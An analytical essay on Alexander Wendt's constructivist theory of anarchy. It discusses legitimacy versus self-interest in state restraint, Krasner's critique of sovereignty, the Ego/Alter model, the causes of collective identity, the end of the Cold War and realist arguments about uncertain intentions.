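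Mutual aid is harder to get by force. A majority could compel a few reluctant members to contribute, but this does not explain why the majority takes part. Everyone would cooperate unwillingly only if a danger threatened them all as a group and had no foreseeable end. Wendt suggests environmental collapse and nuclear war as possible dangers of this kind. An ordinary common enemy would not be enough, because states that unite against such an enemy are only allies.

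A peace that states keep only because they fear war may not count as Kantian. It fits Wendt's definition of friendship, which does not require goodwill. But he says the members of a security community come to regard war as illegitimate, and states that merely fear war have not done so. An observer might see seventy years without fighting and still not know whether the states had given up war or were waiting until it became less dangerous.

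### How enemies come to need each other

In the opposite corner of the grid, states value their enmity. This is puzzling, because a state that tries to destroy its enemies should have no stake in their survival. Wendt replies by distinguishing an interest in conquest from an interest in enmity, which victory would end. Neither side can be strong enough to destroy the other, or it would do so. If the stalemate lasts, states can come to value power politics as an end in itself and to see the struggle as glorious or virtuous. Such a state may lose its sense of purpose once the enemy has gone, which some have offered as an explanation for the drift in American foreign policy after the Cold War.

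Wendt describes three routes to this condition, the most familiar of which is through military-industrial interests. A long arms race creates groups that profit from it and lobby against cuts. Some scholars have suggested that the American and Soviet militaries had a common interest in keeping the Cold War going, because each gained from exaggerating the threat the other posed and from behaving aggressively enough to make the threat more real. This plausibly explains why enmity lasts, but much of it looks like self-interest. A manufacturer that would be just as happy building airliners at the same profit does not value enmity for its own sake. Lobbying leads to legitimacy only if it changes how the state as a whole sees itself, which Wendt thinks it can do.

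Enmity can also strengthen in-group solidarity. David Campbell argued that American leaders periodically invent or exaggerate dangers to maintain a distinction between "us" and "them", and so to justify the existence of their state. Jonathan Mercer began from the idea that members of a group can raise their self-esteem by comparing their group favourably with others. Wendt notes that such favouritism need not lead to aggression. But where states share an understanding that outsiders are to be treated aggressively, they may find enmity rewarding in itself.

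The last route, projected hostility, comes from psychoanalysis, particularly Melanie Klein's work. People who cannot control their own rage or self-hatred may attribute it to someone else, provoke that person into acting it out, and then try to control or destroy it in that person. Howard Stein thought the United States treated the Soviet Union this way during the Cold War, as an unacceptable part of itself. If both sides do it, each supplies the enemy the other needs. Wendt offers this idea more tentatively than the other two. He concedes that it is difficult to apply to states, to measure and to refute, and says he is illustrating a possibility rather than asserting that it is true. But he thinks it would help explain irrational hatreds and the enthusiasm with which people sometimes go to war. The idea deserves little weight until someone finds a good way to test it.

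### Why the United States does not conquer the Bahamas

Wendt's main example of legitimacy among rivals is that the United States does not conquer the Bahamas, although it has the power to do so.

Force poorly explains why the United States does not conquer the Bahamas, because probably no other state could stop an American invasion. Wendt also sees no evidence that the United States wants the islands, and a state that has no wish to conquer is not being coerced when it refrains.

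Wendt doubts that self-interest explains why the United States does not invade the Bahamas, although it looks more promising than force. He thinks it is probably true that an invasion would damage the American reputation for respecting the law, and that the United States can already get most of the benefits of conquest through its economic dominance. But as far as he can tell, policymakers do not make this calculation and may never have made it, so it can hardly be their reason. He also argues that what counts as a good return depends on what a state values. Conquest "paid" for Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan, at least initially, and the United States was willing to accept the burdens of conquering Native Americans. To explain why it does not reason about the Bahamas in the same way, Wendt proposes that the United States has internalised the norm of sovereignty so deeply that it defines its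 own interests in terms of it. In his view, it accepts that the Bahamas has a right to exist and would not think of violating that right.

The absence of calculation is weaker evidence than it seems, because people may no longer deliberate about a question they settled long ago. A commuter who once compared three routes and chose the fastest will take it every morning without reconsidering. She doesn't believe the other roads are forbidden, and she would switch if a bridge closed. American officials might likewise never discuss invading the Bahamas because the answer has long been obvious. No one need have considered the Bahamas in particular, since a general conclusion that conquering recognised states is not worthwhile would cover the case. Wendt suggests that policymakers never made such calculations, which would answer this objection if true, but he offers no historical evidence for it.

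Hurd argues that if self-interest upheld sovereignty, governments would constantly reassess whether respecting their neighbours' borders benefits them, whereas they mostly take borders for granted. But he also accepts that self-interested actors may have limited attention and resources. Such actors have good reason not to reopen settled questions, so constant reassessment seems too strict a test of self-interest.

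Wendt's argument about values is stronger. Profit and loss depend on what a government cares about, so its actions cannot be predicted from material costs alone. But this does not show that the norm of sovereignty explains why the United States conquered Native Americans and has not conquered the Bahamas. The first conquest brought it a large part of a continent, while the Bahamas are small islands that already trade with it and welcome its tourists. A government that cared only about wealth might well have taken the continent and left the islands alone.

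### When the force or the profit goes

The three motives lead to different behaviour once circumstances change. Suppose three governments leave the same undefended island alone. One fears a great power whose navy patrols the area, one earns money from trade through the island's port, and one believes the islanders have a right to their country. In an ordinary year, all three behave the same way. If the navy leaves, the frightened government invades. The trading government stays out while the trade is worth more than the island, but would invade if the trade ended and someone discovered oil there. The government that believes in the islanders' right stays out in either case, even if it loses something by doing so.

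A government that decided long ago that conquest was not in its interest may look principled for years after conquest has become advantageous, because nobody has reassessed the decision. If officials notice the change and order an invasion, their earlier restraint was a habit that grew out of self-interest. If they notice and still refuse to invade, that is good evidence of legitimacy. The Bahamas example cannot distinguish the two, because Wendt describes no time when conquest would clearly have been advantageous.

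Wendt thinks restraint can break down even when states consider it legitimate. States seldom identify with each other completely, and they tend to put their own members first. He expects even close friends to argue about who pays for the common defence, and accepts that unresolved arguments could undermine the friendship. But he has much less confidence in self-interest as a basis for restraint. He doubts that a Kantian culture could become established if states kept asking whether it benefited them, because friendship demands so much of them.

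Deep internalisation makes bad cultures durable as well as good ones. States that behave as enemies only because they have to may stop once the pressure eases. If they have come to need an enemy, removing the original danger is not enough to end the hostility. Arms manufacturers still want orders, leaders still want a united public, and citizens would have to give up part of what their country means to them. An enmity that states value would be harder to end than a friendship they keep up only for profit. Wendt concludes that realists, who think shared ideas matter little, should expect cultural change to be easy, and that constructivists should expect it to be hard.

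Wendt speaks of degrees of internalisation rather than stages because the process does not have to be slow. A state may internalise a norm almost at once if it suits what the state already wants. Otherwise he expects internalisation to deepen with time, as practices become habits and people stop weighing their costs and benefits. This makes long-standing restraint especially hard to interpret, because a policy adopted out of self-interest can become a habit without anyone coming to believe that it is right.

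### The problem of evidence

Scholars, like governments, struggle to tell why states comply with a rule. Hurd considers five ways of finding out and thinks all of them are flawed. Counting how often states comply does not help much, whether the rate is 70 percent or 98 percent, because force, self-interest and legitimacy all lead to compliance. Leaders' own explanations are unreliable, since some want to look like good international citizens and others like hard-headed strategists. The excuses of rule-breakers may be more revealing. A government that justifies a breach seems to accept that the rule applies to it, though it may be insincere. When other states defend a threatened rule, that may also suggest they see it as legitimate, but they could be acting out of fear or for gain.

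One of Hurd's examples shows how hard it is to tell legitimacy from self-interest. In 1994 the United Nations Security Council was considering sanctions against North Korea over its nuclear programme. Japan opposed strong sanctions and worked to delay or weaken them. The sanctions would have required Japan to stop Koreans living there from sending money home, which brought North Korea somewhere between $600 million and $1.8 billion a year. The Japanese government nevertheless announced in advance that it would abide by whatever the Council decided. Hurd takes this as a strong sign that Japan accepted the Council's decisions as legitimate, but he acknowledges that Japan may have wanted to look like a good member of the community to help its case for a permanent seat.

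Hurd argues by elimination that states respect sovereignty because they see it as legitimate. He first considers whether force alone keeps states from invading each other. This explanation fits some borders, such as the one between Iran and Iraq in the 1970s and 1980s, which shifted with the balance of forces. But many borders in Western Europe are undefended, and Canada could not defend its border against the United States however much it spent. If only force protected such countries, many more of them would have disappeared. By Hurd's count in 1999, conquest had eliminated just one state, South Vietnam, since 1945. He then rejects self-interest because he does not see governments constantly recalculating whether to respect sovereignty.

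The argument against force is fairly persuasive, though it should account better for outside protectors. A country may leave its border undefended because it expects allies to come to its aid. This cannot explain Canada's safety from the United States, since no ally of Canada could stop an American invasion. The argument against self-interest is weaker, because it relies on the test of constant recalculation. Moreover, ruling out force and self-interest establishes legitimacy as the motive only if there are no other candidates, and the argument leaves out habit.

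Hurd thinks it is incoherent to say that a legitimate rule makes an actor go against its interests, because once the actor has internalised the rule, following it is part of what the actor wants. He is right about interests as the actor sees them, but researchers can still test for legitimacy by asking whether a government knowingly gave up land, money or safety that it would otherwise have taken. The island example uses this test.

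A state's motive is also hard to identify because a state has no single mind. Suganami considers the state as an intentional agent to be a useful fiction, and Hurd admits that it is contentious to treat states as actors that can "feel" the pull of a rule. Inside one government, a lawyer may think an invasion would be wrong, a finance minister may think it too expensive, and a general may fear the response. Their country stays at peace for all of these reasons, and the mixture may change with the next election. Wendt's degrees are therefore easier to apply to particular officials, or to the reasons on which a government settles, than to a state as a whole.

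### Sovereignty as organised hypocrisy

Stephen Krasner doubts that the norm of sovereignty restrains states nearly as much as Wendt and Hurd believe. In *Rethinking the sovereign state model* (2001), he calls sovereignty a case of "organized hypocrisy", in which a norm lasts for centuries while actors regularly say one thing and do another. He distinguishes a logic of appropriateness, in which actors do what their role or a rule requires, from a logic of consequences, in which they do what gets them the results they want. He holds that actors in international politics usually follow the logic of consequences, because states differ greatly in power and rulers answer to people at home who may not care about international norms. Norms also conflict, as human rights do with non-intervention, and no authority exists to decide between them. In Wendt's terms, Krasner's rulers have internalised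 sovereignty no further than self-interest.

His evidence includes the major peace settlements since 1648, all of which, he argues, restricted some state's authority over its own affairs. The Peace of Westphalia, which textbooks treat as the origin of sovereign statehood, required German rulers to tolerate certain religious minorities. After the First World War, the victors imposed minority protections on the new states of central and eastern Europe but accepted none for themselves. The Dayton agreement of 1995 gave Bosnia a human rights chamber in which foreigners held eight of the fourteen seats.

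These cases concern interference in how a state governs itself, whereas the core of Wendt's Lockean culture is a state's right to exist. Krasner also separates the two issues in his earlier book, *Sovereignty* (1999), where he found that rulers had usually recognised only independent states but had treated the right to exclude outside authority much more provisionally. A state can lose control of its laws on minorities without being in danger of conquest. Much of Krasner's evidence is therefore compatible with a Lockean culture, although it counts against Wendt's broader claim that almost all states obey the norms of sovereignty almost all of the time.

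Philpott (2001), in *Usurping the Sovereignty of Sovereignty?*, objected that Krasner's book counts breaches of sovereignty but not compliance with it. Judging how often states respect sovereignty would require considering every state, policy area and year, and Philpott suspects that respect would far outweigh violation. He also finds some of the breaches trivial, such as human rights agreements with no means of enforcement. Krasner had anticipated the charge and replied that he had looked wherever violations were likely and had found them, but this is a poor way to estimate how common they are. Peace settlements are similarly weak evidence because they are made when victors are most able to dictate terms.

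Philpott's count would not settle the matter in Wendt's favour, however, because it would show that states usually comply but not why. Philpott himself notes that they might comply because they think it appropriate, because they benefit from stable rules, or for reasons unrelated to the norm. Krasner would have to study the cases in which states complied to show that norms have no effect, and his critics cannot show an effect just by counting those cases.

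Philpott also argues that Krasner overlooks what sovereignty does besides restraining behaviour. Some rules are constitutive: they define a game and its players, as the rules of chess do. Krasner denied that sovereignty is like this, because moving a bishop straight ahead ends a game of chess, while international politics carries on after an intervention. Philpott instead compares it to a casual game of basketball, in which players foul constantly but still know what a foul is. Unless states shared an idea of who is sovereign, nobody could call an intervention a violation, and Krasner could not explain why rulers keep returning to a norm they so often break. Krasner also holds that the great powers used sovereignty to consolidate their dominance. Hurd similarly replies that they would have gained little from making their power look legitimate if legitimacy had no effect on anyone.

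These replies show that the norm exists and that rulers find it useful, but rulers can know a norm and still follow it only when they expect to be caught breaking it. The Soviet satellites in eastern Europe are a harder case for Wendt than most of Krasner's examples. Other countries recognised them as states, and they could sign treaties, yet Moscow imposed their communist regimes. Rivals in Wendt's sense are supposed to respect each other's liberty as well as each other's existence. Self-interest can explain both Moscow's respect for the satellites' formal independence and its control over their governments, whereas a belief that sovereignty was legitimate can explain only the first.

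## How practice builds and changes a culture

Wendt argues that a culture of anarchy lasts only as long as states act in ways that confirm it. With every invasion, treaty or act of restraint, they either maintain the culture or change it slightly. Because of how states treat each other, a government that respects a border out of fear or for profit may come to believe the border is right, and one that already believes this may stop.

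Game theorists usually describe the same dealings more simply. In their account, which Wendt calls rationalist, each state starts with fixed wants and adjusts its behaviour as its incentives change. It may learn that an opponent is tougher than it thought, but its wants stay the same. The political scientist Joseph Nye called this simple learning and distinguished it from complex learning, in which experience also changes an actor's identity and interests. Wendt thinks the rationalist account works well over short periods, when wants are likely to stay the same, but less well over decades.

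### The first encounter

Wendt turned his 1992 thought experiment about states that have never met into a model with two actors, Ego and Alter, neither of which has an inner drive to conquer. The model comes from symbolic interactionism, a school of sociology that grew out of George Herbert Mead's work on how people form a sense of self by dealing with others.

Ego begins with a gesture. It may advance, retreat, brandish its weapons, lay them down or attack. Alter cannot see the intention behind the gesture, so it has to infer it from physical features, such as direction, noise, numbers and immediate results, and from what it would mean by such a gesture itself. Alter then makes its own gesture, which Ego interprets in turn. Both now have some expectations of each other, however tentative, and take them into the next round. If they repeat this often enough, the expectations become stable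 and each side's private beliefs become shared knowledge.

Wendt gives the example of aliens visiting Earth. If they arrived with a thousand spaceships and destroyed New York, people would treat them as a threat. If they came in a single ship and seemed to say they came in peace, people would stay alert but would probably try to reassure them. People might be wrong about the aliens' intentions in both cases, so the possibility of error does not explain why people would fight in one case and talk in the other.

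The 1999 book adds roles to this model. When Ego takes a role, it also casts Alter in a matching one, because a trader needs a trading partner and a conqueror needs someone to conquer. Sociologists call this altercasting. Each side rewards behaviour that fits its own view of the situation and punishes behaviour that doesn't, and the stronger side usually has more influence over the result.

Actors also come to see themselves as others treat them, a process known as reflected appraisals. Suppose Ego treats Alter as an object to use or remove. Alter concludes that Ego sees it as having no rights. Since this endangers its basic needs, Alter decides it can rely only on itself and starts to ignore Ego's needs as well. Ego then has good reason to be wary of Alter. After enough rounds, both know they are enemies, and each knows that the other knows it. If Ego instead keeps helping Alter when it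 has nothing obvious to gain, Alter might at first suspect a trick or take Ego for a fool, but it may learn to see both of them as friends.

Wendt's comparison of this process to a mirror fits the hostile case only loosely. Ego treated Alter as prey, but Alter became an enemy. Wendt attributes the difference to Alter's basic needs, which make it resist a role that would destroy it. What Alter becomes therefore depends partly on whether it can resist, not only on how Ego sees it.

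In both the hostile and the friendly sequence, each side has to imagine how it looks to the other. Wendt calls this perspective-taking and distinguishes it from empathy, which means experiencing the other's welfare as one's own. A general planning an ambush, for example, uses perspective-taking without empathy. Game theorists accept this part of the model, since their players also reason about what others expect of them, but they disagree with Wendt about whether the players' wants change during the game.

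### What Ego and Alter bring with them

Naeem Inayatullah and David Blaney objected in 1995 that actors never meet in such a bare condition. A student essay on E-International Relations, *An Ontological Review of Wendt's 'Anarchy Is What States Make of It'*, sets out their argument. Ego and Alter need a reason to take an interest in each other, and the only motive Wendt gives them is survival, which is close to the neorealist starting point he wanted to avoid. Real peoples also have myths, texts and traditions that shape their ideas of strangers before they meet any. Some treat an outsider as a thing and others as a fully human agent. Inayatullah and Blaney therefore wanted scholars to compare how cultures picture themselves and others before contact, as well as study what happens afterwards.

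One step of the 1992 model already supports them. Alter interprets Ego's gesture partly by asking what it would itself mean by such a gesture, and it can only know this from its domestic experience.

In the 1999 book, Wendt concedes that Ego and Alter are not blank slates. They bring material needs, but also ideas about who they are, which they formed in earlier dealings with others. They can present themselves as conquerors, explorers, traders or missionaries. But Wendt takes these ideas as given. This matters because, in his account of how states learn to be enemies, he says that the way Ego and Alter represent themselves at the beginning determines how the rest of the encounter goes. So the model can explain how hostility becomes mutual and lasting, but not why the Spanish arrived in the Americas as conquerors. The objection matters less for modern states, because their ideas about each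 other come partly from centuries of contact.

### How enmity could spread

Ego and Alter are only two actors, but a Hobbesian culture covers a whole system. Wendt considers three ways an identity can spread through a population of states. Under natural selection, states with some identities survive more often than states with others, without any state having to learn. Under imitation, states copy those they regard as successful. Under social learning, states go through the same process as Ego and Alter. Wendt groups imitation and social learning as cultural selection because both depend on actors' ability to think.

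Natural selection is the explanation of Hobbesian systems that best fits realism. Favouring one's own group need not lead to aggression, but in a world without institutions, states that do turn aggressive will tend to prosper at the expense of the rest. As Wendt put it in 1992, one predator will best a hundred pacifists. He cites the anthropologist Robert Carneiro's estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 in the late twentieth century. This fall is weak evidence for the argument, because political units also disappear by joining together, as the American states did in 1789, and we cannot tell from a count of the survivors whether they were more aggressive than the others.

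The harm a predatory state does depends on when it appears. If it attacks soon after first contact, its victims defend themselves separately and may later combine. If they already live in a Hobbesian culture, they will struggle to combine because they distrust each other as well as the predator. If they already identify with each other's security, they will defend any of them it attacks, but if they are too weak to win, the balance of power returns.

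How a predatory state can change also depends on why it became aggressive. A state that is aggressive for purely domestic reasons will stay so until others defeat it or it changes from within. One that became aggressive because others had victimised it might change if other states reassure it.

Natural selection works slowly, whereas imitation can change a population within a generation. A state that sees its trusting neighbours lose wars can adopt power politics before it is in danger itself. Once people admire victory in war, the state has a second reason to adopt power politics. Wendt stresses that standards of success are cultural, since states that conquered others once won glory but now become pariahs.

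Wendt does not settle which mechanism produced Hobbesian systems. He thinks natural selection may well explain how Hobbesian identities emerged some three thousand years ago, suggests that imitation may have done more in practice to spread them, and shows that social learning could have had the same result. He is more definite about the present. Natural selection requires some states to die, and recognised states have seldom died since 1648. It therefore has only a marginal influence on what states are like today, which depends almost entirely on cultural selection. If states stopped recognising each other's sovereignty, however, natural selection would matter again.

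States clearly continue to imitate one another. The sociologist John Meyer and his colleagues documented states becoming more alike in the late twentieth century, even though they did not need to do so to survive. But a state can join a community by copying its members only if the community already exists, so Wendt relies on social learning to explain how friendship among states begins.

### Tipping points

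Two states can become friends without changing the culture around them. In Wendt's example, a Lockean system with 200 members stays Lockean when two of them become friends, unless perhaps those two are its only superpowers. An end to the rivalry between France and Germany would not change the international system unless other great powers also ended theirs. A culture changes only when enough important states have changed to take it past a tipping point.

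Whether a state changes its behavior often depends on how many others already have. Suppose ten states are enemies, and one will restrain itself whatever the others do. A second will follow once one state has done so, a third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, which waits for nine. All ten will change. But if the second state also waits for two, nobody follows the first, and the culture stays as it was. Because two almost identical groups of states can end up with different cultures, it is very difficult to predict when a culture will change, even for an observer who knows most of the governments well. Wendt acknowledges that he explains how identities change in particular relationships but leaves open what makes enough of them change at once.

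Wendt expects changes of culture to be rare, because even governments that want to change face institutions that reward the old conduct and penalise the new.

### Four causes of collective identity

Wendt's main question about change is how rivals could become friends, which he saw in 1999 as the problem then facing states. To become friends in the full sense, they would have to form a collective identity, so that each counted the other's welfare as part of its own. States may first help each other for selfish reasons, without any goodwill, but Wendt expects their selfish identities to weaken if they keep doing so. Helpful behaviour is then both a cause and an effect of collective identity. Wendt considers this circularity harmless because a state can act like a friend before it becomes one.

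Wendt names four causes of collective identity among states. Interdependence, common fate and homogeneity are efficient causes, which give states a positive reason to identify with each other. Self-restraint is a permissive cause, which makes this identification possible but does not motivate it. Self-restraint and any one of the efficient causes are enough, so states with little need of each other could still form a collective identity if they shared a common fate or were sufficiently alike. Having more of the efficient causes makes a collective identity more likely. Without self-restraint, states will be too afraid of each other to form one, and self-restraint on its own may lead only to indifference.

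Actors are interdependent when the result for each depends on what the others choose. The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied this with a computer tournament of the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. When the same players meet repeatedly, they can sustain cooperation by playing tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. Axelrod's players remain selfish throughout, but Wendt thinks that real actors who keep cooperating may start to care about each other, and that they can speed this up by talking about what "we" should do.

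Suppose two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, while a player who cheats a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. A selfish player facing a cooperator will cheat, because 5 is more than 3. If the same player values the other's points as much as its own, cooperating is worth 6 and cheating is worth 5. Cooperating is also better against a cheat, since it is worth 5 and cheating back is worth 2. Even partial identification can be enough. With these numbers, a player will always cooperate if it values the other's points more than two-thirds as much as its own. This fits Wendt's view that states seldom identify with each other completely.

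Common fate means that each actor's welfare depends on what happens to the group as a whole. It usually comes from a third party or an outside danger, and the members need not have had any dealings with each other. Native American peoples shared a common fate because Europeans treated them all as savages. Members of a group do not always recognise that they share a fate. In the early nineteenth century, the Shawnee leader Tecumseh travelled through the Ohio River Basin trying to persuade other Native Americans that they faced the same danger and should unite.

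Wendt takes another difficulty from evolutionary biology. A group of altruists may do better than a group of egoists, but egoists do better than altruists within any group. That unity would help everyone therefore does not explain why any particular member contributes. Wendt answers that leaders persuade members to see themselves as a group, and that repeated cooperation becomes a habit that can outlast the threat, as it may have done in NATO.

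Homogeneity means that actors are alike, either because they are all states or because they govern themselves in similar ways. States with similar institutions have fewer reasons to quarrel and may more easily see each other as the same kind of actor. But homogeneity is the weakest of the efficient causes. Europe's monarchies fought each other for centuries despite being very similar, and Arab states share a language and religion but have shown little unity. Similarity can even lead groups to emphasise small differences to remain distinct. Similar states also have less to offer each other, which reduces interdependence.

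### Why self-restraint matters most

All three efficient causes leave states afraid of being exploited. A state that relies on a neighbour for fuel, or plans its defence around that neighbour's army, gives the neighbour a way to hurt it, and the possible harm grows with interdependence. A state that identifies with others must give their needs some weight, and may worry that the group will sacrifice it. Under anarchy, it has no government to appeal to if this happens.

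Outside constraints, such as the danger of nuclear war, can reduce the fear. But states that rely only on such constraints have to keep watching for attempts to get around them, such as a new weapon that breaks the stalemate. Wendt therefore thinks that friendship requires a belief that the other state will hold back of its own accord. Lockean culture already provides some of this belief. A state that trusts the wrong rival is unlikely to lose its independence, so it can take the risk.

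States have three ways to learn that others will restrain themselves. The slowest is to watch other states keep the rules year after year without complaint. They can also look at how another state settles disputes at home, since democracies tend to deal with each other by the peaceful methods they use domestically. Where neither method works, a state can bind itself by making a visible sacrifice without asking for a particular favour in return.

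Wendt cites Ukraine's decision to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory as an example of self-binding. He had noted that such a sacrifice makes sense only if the state expects no serious harm from it. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 showed how wrong that expectation can be, and other governments are likely to remember it when asked to disarm first.

The claim that one efficient cause is enough, given self-restraint, is hard to test. France and Germany are Wendt's clearest example of rivals who became friends, but they had close economic ties, similar political systems and a common danger from the Soviet Union, so we cannot tell from their friendship which of these was necessary. When a friendship fails, a defender of the theory can always say that the parties did not trust each other's restraint enough. A fair test would have to measure that trust before anyone knew how the relationship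 turned out.

### How the Cold War ended

Wendt offered Mikhail Gorbachev's foreign policy as an example of a state deliberately changing its relationship with an enemy. Slowly building cooperation through tit for tat was unlikely to achieve this, because states that deeply distrust each other will not take the risks involved. But Wendt held that actors can step back from a role. Following Mead, he distinguished the "me", which is what others expect of an actor, from the "I", which decides how to respond. An actor is likely to question its role when the role no longer fits its situation and the actor would not lose more than it gained by changing it.

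On his account, the change began when Soviet leaders stopped agreeing on who they were. They had held to Lenin's theory that capitalist and socialist states were bound to conflict. This consensus broke down in the 1980s because the country could not keep up with the West economically, technologically or militarily, the government was losing legitimacy at home, and the West had assured Soviet leaders that it did not intend to invade. Gorbachev and his advisers then re-examined the conflict and concluded that aggressive Soviet behaviour had helped to sustain it.

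Soviet leaders called their approach New Thinking, and took unilateral steps to remove the West's excuse for fearing them. The Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan and made larger arms cuts than it asked of the other side. Snyder (1988) noted that Gorbachev had also accepted the American "zero option" as the basis for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and had proposed reorganising both alliances' conventional forces along strictly defensive lines. In Wendt's terms this was altercasting, since Gorbachev treated the West as a partner in the hope that it would become one. Wendt added that the policy would not last unless the West rewarded it.

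In the 1999 book, Wendt used the same example to argue against Waltz. If structure is a matter of capabilities, it changed in 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up. But the great powers' behaviour changed dramatically after 1989 and little after 1991. He concluded that the important change was in how the two sides saw each other.

Wendt's comparison of 1989 with 1991 assumes that Soviet power was roughly intact until 1991. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, disputed this. They argued that material pressure on the Soviet Union in the 1980s was much greater than scholars had thought, partly because production elsewhere was becoming global and the Soviet Union was shut out of it. They described the new ideas as largely endogenous to this pressure, meaning that the ideas spread because material conditions were changing and were not a separate cause.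 Trachtenberg, in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, explains why timing is important to their case. Brooks and Wohlforth held that Soviet leaders only began to agonise over decline in the early 1980s, when it had become undeniable. If they are right, the material change came before the change in policy, and Wendt's comparison is much weaker.

Brooks and Wohlforth (2002) restate their evidence in a reply to critics, *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*. The most useful part concerns the "old thinkers", officials who did not share Gorbachev's outlook. If ideas had been decisive, these officials should have responded to decline very differently, but Brooks and Wohlforth report that they saw the economic trends much as the reformers did. Brezhnev, Andropov and Chernenko, the three leaders before Gorbachev, had each tried to hold down military spending.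 Yegor Ligachev, a leading conservative, said that the economy could not breathe normally when the military took 18 percent of national income. Conservatives opposed particular concessions, but Brooks and Wohlforth found no evidence of a general alternative to cutting back.

Robert English, in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, defended the claim that the new thinkers had influence. He accepted that economic decline was necessary for the reforms but not that it was sufficient. He argued that the reformers held their beliefs out of idealism, that many conservatives gave in without agreeing, and that Gorbachev had intended radical changes from the start. As evidence of an alternative course, he cited an interview with General Makhmut Gareev, who had favoured leaving costly Third World commitments, staying out of Afghanistan and no longer matching every American weapon.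 Brooks and Wohlforth reply that this was itself a plan for retrenchment, and that Gareev also wanted a crash programme in military technology, though the military already took 80 percent of Soviet spending on science.

Their argument is stronger here, because an alternative that consists largely of cuts does not show that the Soviet Union had a promising way to avoid them. But they claim only that decline made retrenchment the most likely response, not an inevitable one, and they agree that ideas played some part. Wendt had listed economic failure among the causes of the change. He also wrote in 1999 that objective conditions may have forced the Soviets to change their ideas, but that those ideas were, in an important sense, the Cold War. The two sides disagree mainly about how likely another leader, facing the same economy, would have been to do the same, which cannot be tested.

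The Soviet withdrawal from Eastern Europe is a problem for Wendt's reading, which counts it as a deliberate sacrifice to win trust. Brooks and Wohlforth think that Gorbachev would have been happy to keep the region if its citizens had not organised to overthrow their governments, and that Moscow had become less willing to do what was needed to hold it. If so, the withdrawal was less a planned gesture than a result of that reluctance.

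Wendt's model is better at explaining the Western response. Economic decline can explain why the Soviet Union made concessions, but it does not by itself explain why Western governments stopped treating the country as an enemy while it still had thousands of nuclear warheads. They had to interpret what it was doing, as Alter interprets Ego's gestures. The same warheads may also have made the concessions less dangerous for Moscow, since they could deter an invasion even after it gave up some territory and troops. Craig (2012), in *The end of the cold war and soviet collapse*, argues that neither realists nor liberals can answer the larger questions about the Soviet collapse without making the nuclear revolution central.

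It is harder to say whether the Soviet Union also changed what it wanted. If it held back mainly because it could no longer afford the contest, its restraint rested on self-interest and would be likely to weaken as Russia regained strength. The invasion of Ukraine is consistent with that, but also with Wendt's warning that New Thinking would not last if the West failed to reward it, and with the simpler explanation that later leaders in Moscow never shared Gorbachev's ideas.

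## The objection that intentions cannot be known

Western governments in the late 1980s had to judge what Gorbachev intended by his concessions, and in Wendt's model such judgements help turn enemies into friends. Many realists reply that no government can be sure enough of another's intentions to rely on them for its safety. If they are right, even states that all want peace will keep preparing for war, whatever ideas they share.

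The best-known version of this argument is in Mearsheimer's *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994). He assumes that states live under anarchy, have some ability to attack each other, can never be certain of each other's intentions, want above all to survive, and think strategically about how to do so. None of these assumptions makes states aggressive on its own, and survival is a defensive goal, but he argues that together they lead states to fear each other, rely only on themselves and seek as much power over others as they can get. He maintains this view in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026), where he writes that states in anarchy "have no choice but to compete" (quoted in India's World's summary of the article).

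### From hidden intentions to worst-case planning

The argument begins with secrecy. Sebastian Rosato developed this part of it in a 2014/15 article on the "inscrutable intentions" of great powers and summarized it in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015). He argues that even in a democracy, only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival, and they can lie if asked. Other governments have to rely on indirect evidence, which Rosato thinks is poor. Historians with access to the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or hegemony. Even if historians knew which of these each state wanted, they would not know what it planned to do, because a state that wants only security may try to get it by eliminating its rivals.

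Deception makes evidence of a state's intentions less reliable. A state planning an attack has good reason to look peaceful so that its victim relaxes, while a peaceful state may want to look aggressive to deter others. Since every government knows this, it has to discount both reassurances and threats.

Intentions can also change. A government that learned its neighbour's present plans would still not know what the neighbour will plan after an election, a new invention or a shift in the balance of power. Rosato considers this a bigger problem than secrecy. He accepts that past behaviour may be informative if a state has the same leader, goals, domestic politics and international situation as before, but he thinks these rarely stay the same.

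The last step in the argument is that misplaced trust is more dangerous for a state than for a firm. A firm that trusts the wrong supplier loses money, but Mearsheimer points out that a war can destroy a state, and there is no higher authority to rescue it. Cheating on a military agreement is especially dangerous because weapons can quickly shift the balance of power and give the cheater a chance to win decisively. A prudent state therefore prepares for the worst, even if it thinks the worst is unlikely.

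Dale Copeland used this argument against Wendt in "The Constructivist Challenge to Structural Realism" (2000), reprinted in *Constructivism and International Relations*. He held that Wendt does not deal adequately with uncertainty, which can lead states to fight even when all of them want only security. The E-International Relations essay that set out Inayatullah and Blaney's criticism also takes up Copeland's, and adds that constructivism makes the problem worse. If practice can turn an enemy into a friend, it can also do the reverse, so a government that believes Wendt has an extra reason to worry about what its neighbour will want in twenty years. Wendt can answer that deeply internalised norms change slowly, but outsiders can hardly tell how deeply a state has internalised a norm.

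### Possibility and probability

Wendt accepts that states cannot be certain of each other's intentions. In *Constructing International Politics*, a reply to Mearsheimer, Wendt (1995) accepted all five realist assumptions but denied that the conclusion follows from them. He pointed out that he could not be certain of being safe when he walked to class either, even though he lived under a government. War is always possible under anarchy, but it may be very unlikely, and a state that treats every possible attack as probable is imprudent.

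Wendt developed the point in his 1999 book. No knowledge is completely certain, so he asks whether states are uncertain enough about each other to justify assuming the worst. He thinks that in most cases they are not. He writes that it would be "crazy" for Norway and Sweden, or Kenya and Tanzania, to treat each other as enemies. North and South Korea are an exception, and he thinks such exceptions show how unusual enmity has become.

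Wendt attributes this confidence to the institution of sovereignty. States have long left recognised states in existence, and each can infer from this record what the others are likely to do. Similarly, a driver who goes through a green light relies on strangers to stop at the red one without knowing anything about their characters.

One of Mearsheimer's own examples shows that states can doubt an ally's intentions without planning for the worst. When Germany was about to reunify, Britain and France began to worry about the dangers, although they had been its allies for decades. Mearsheimer would expect such doubts, but neither country prepared for war with Germany, which is much how Wendt would expect allies to behave.

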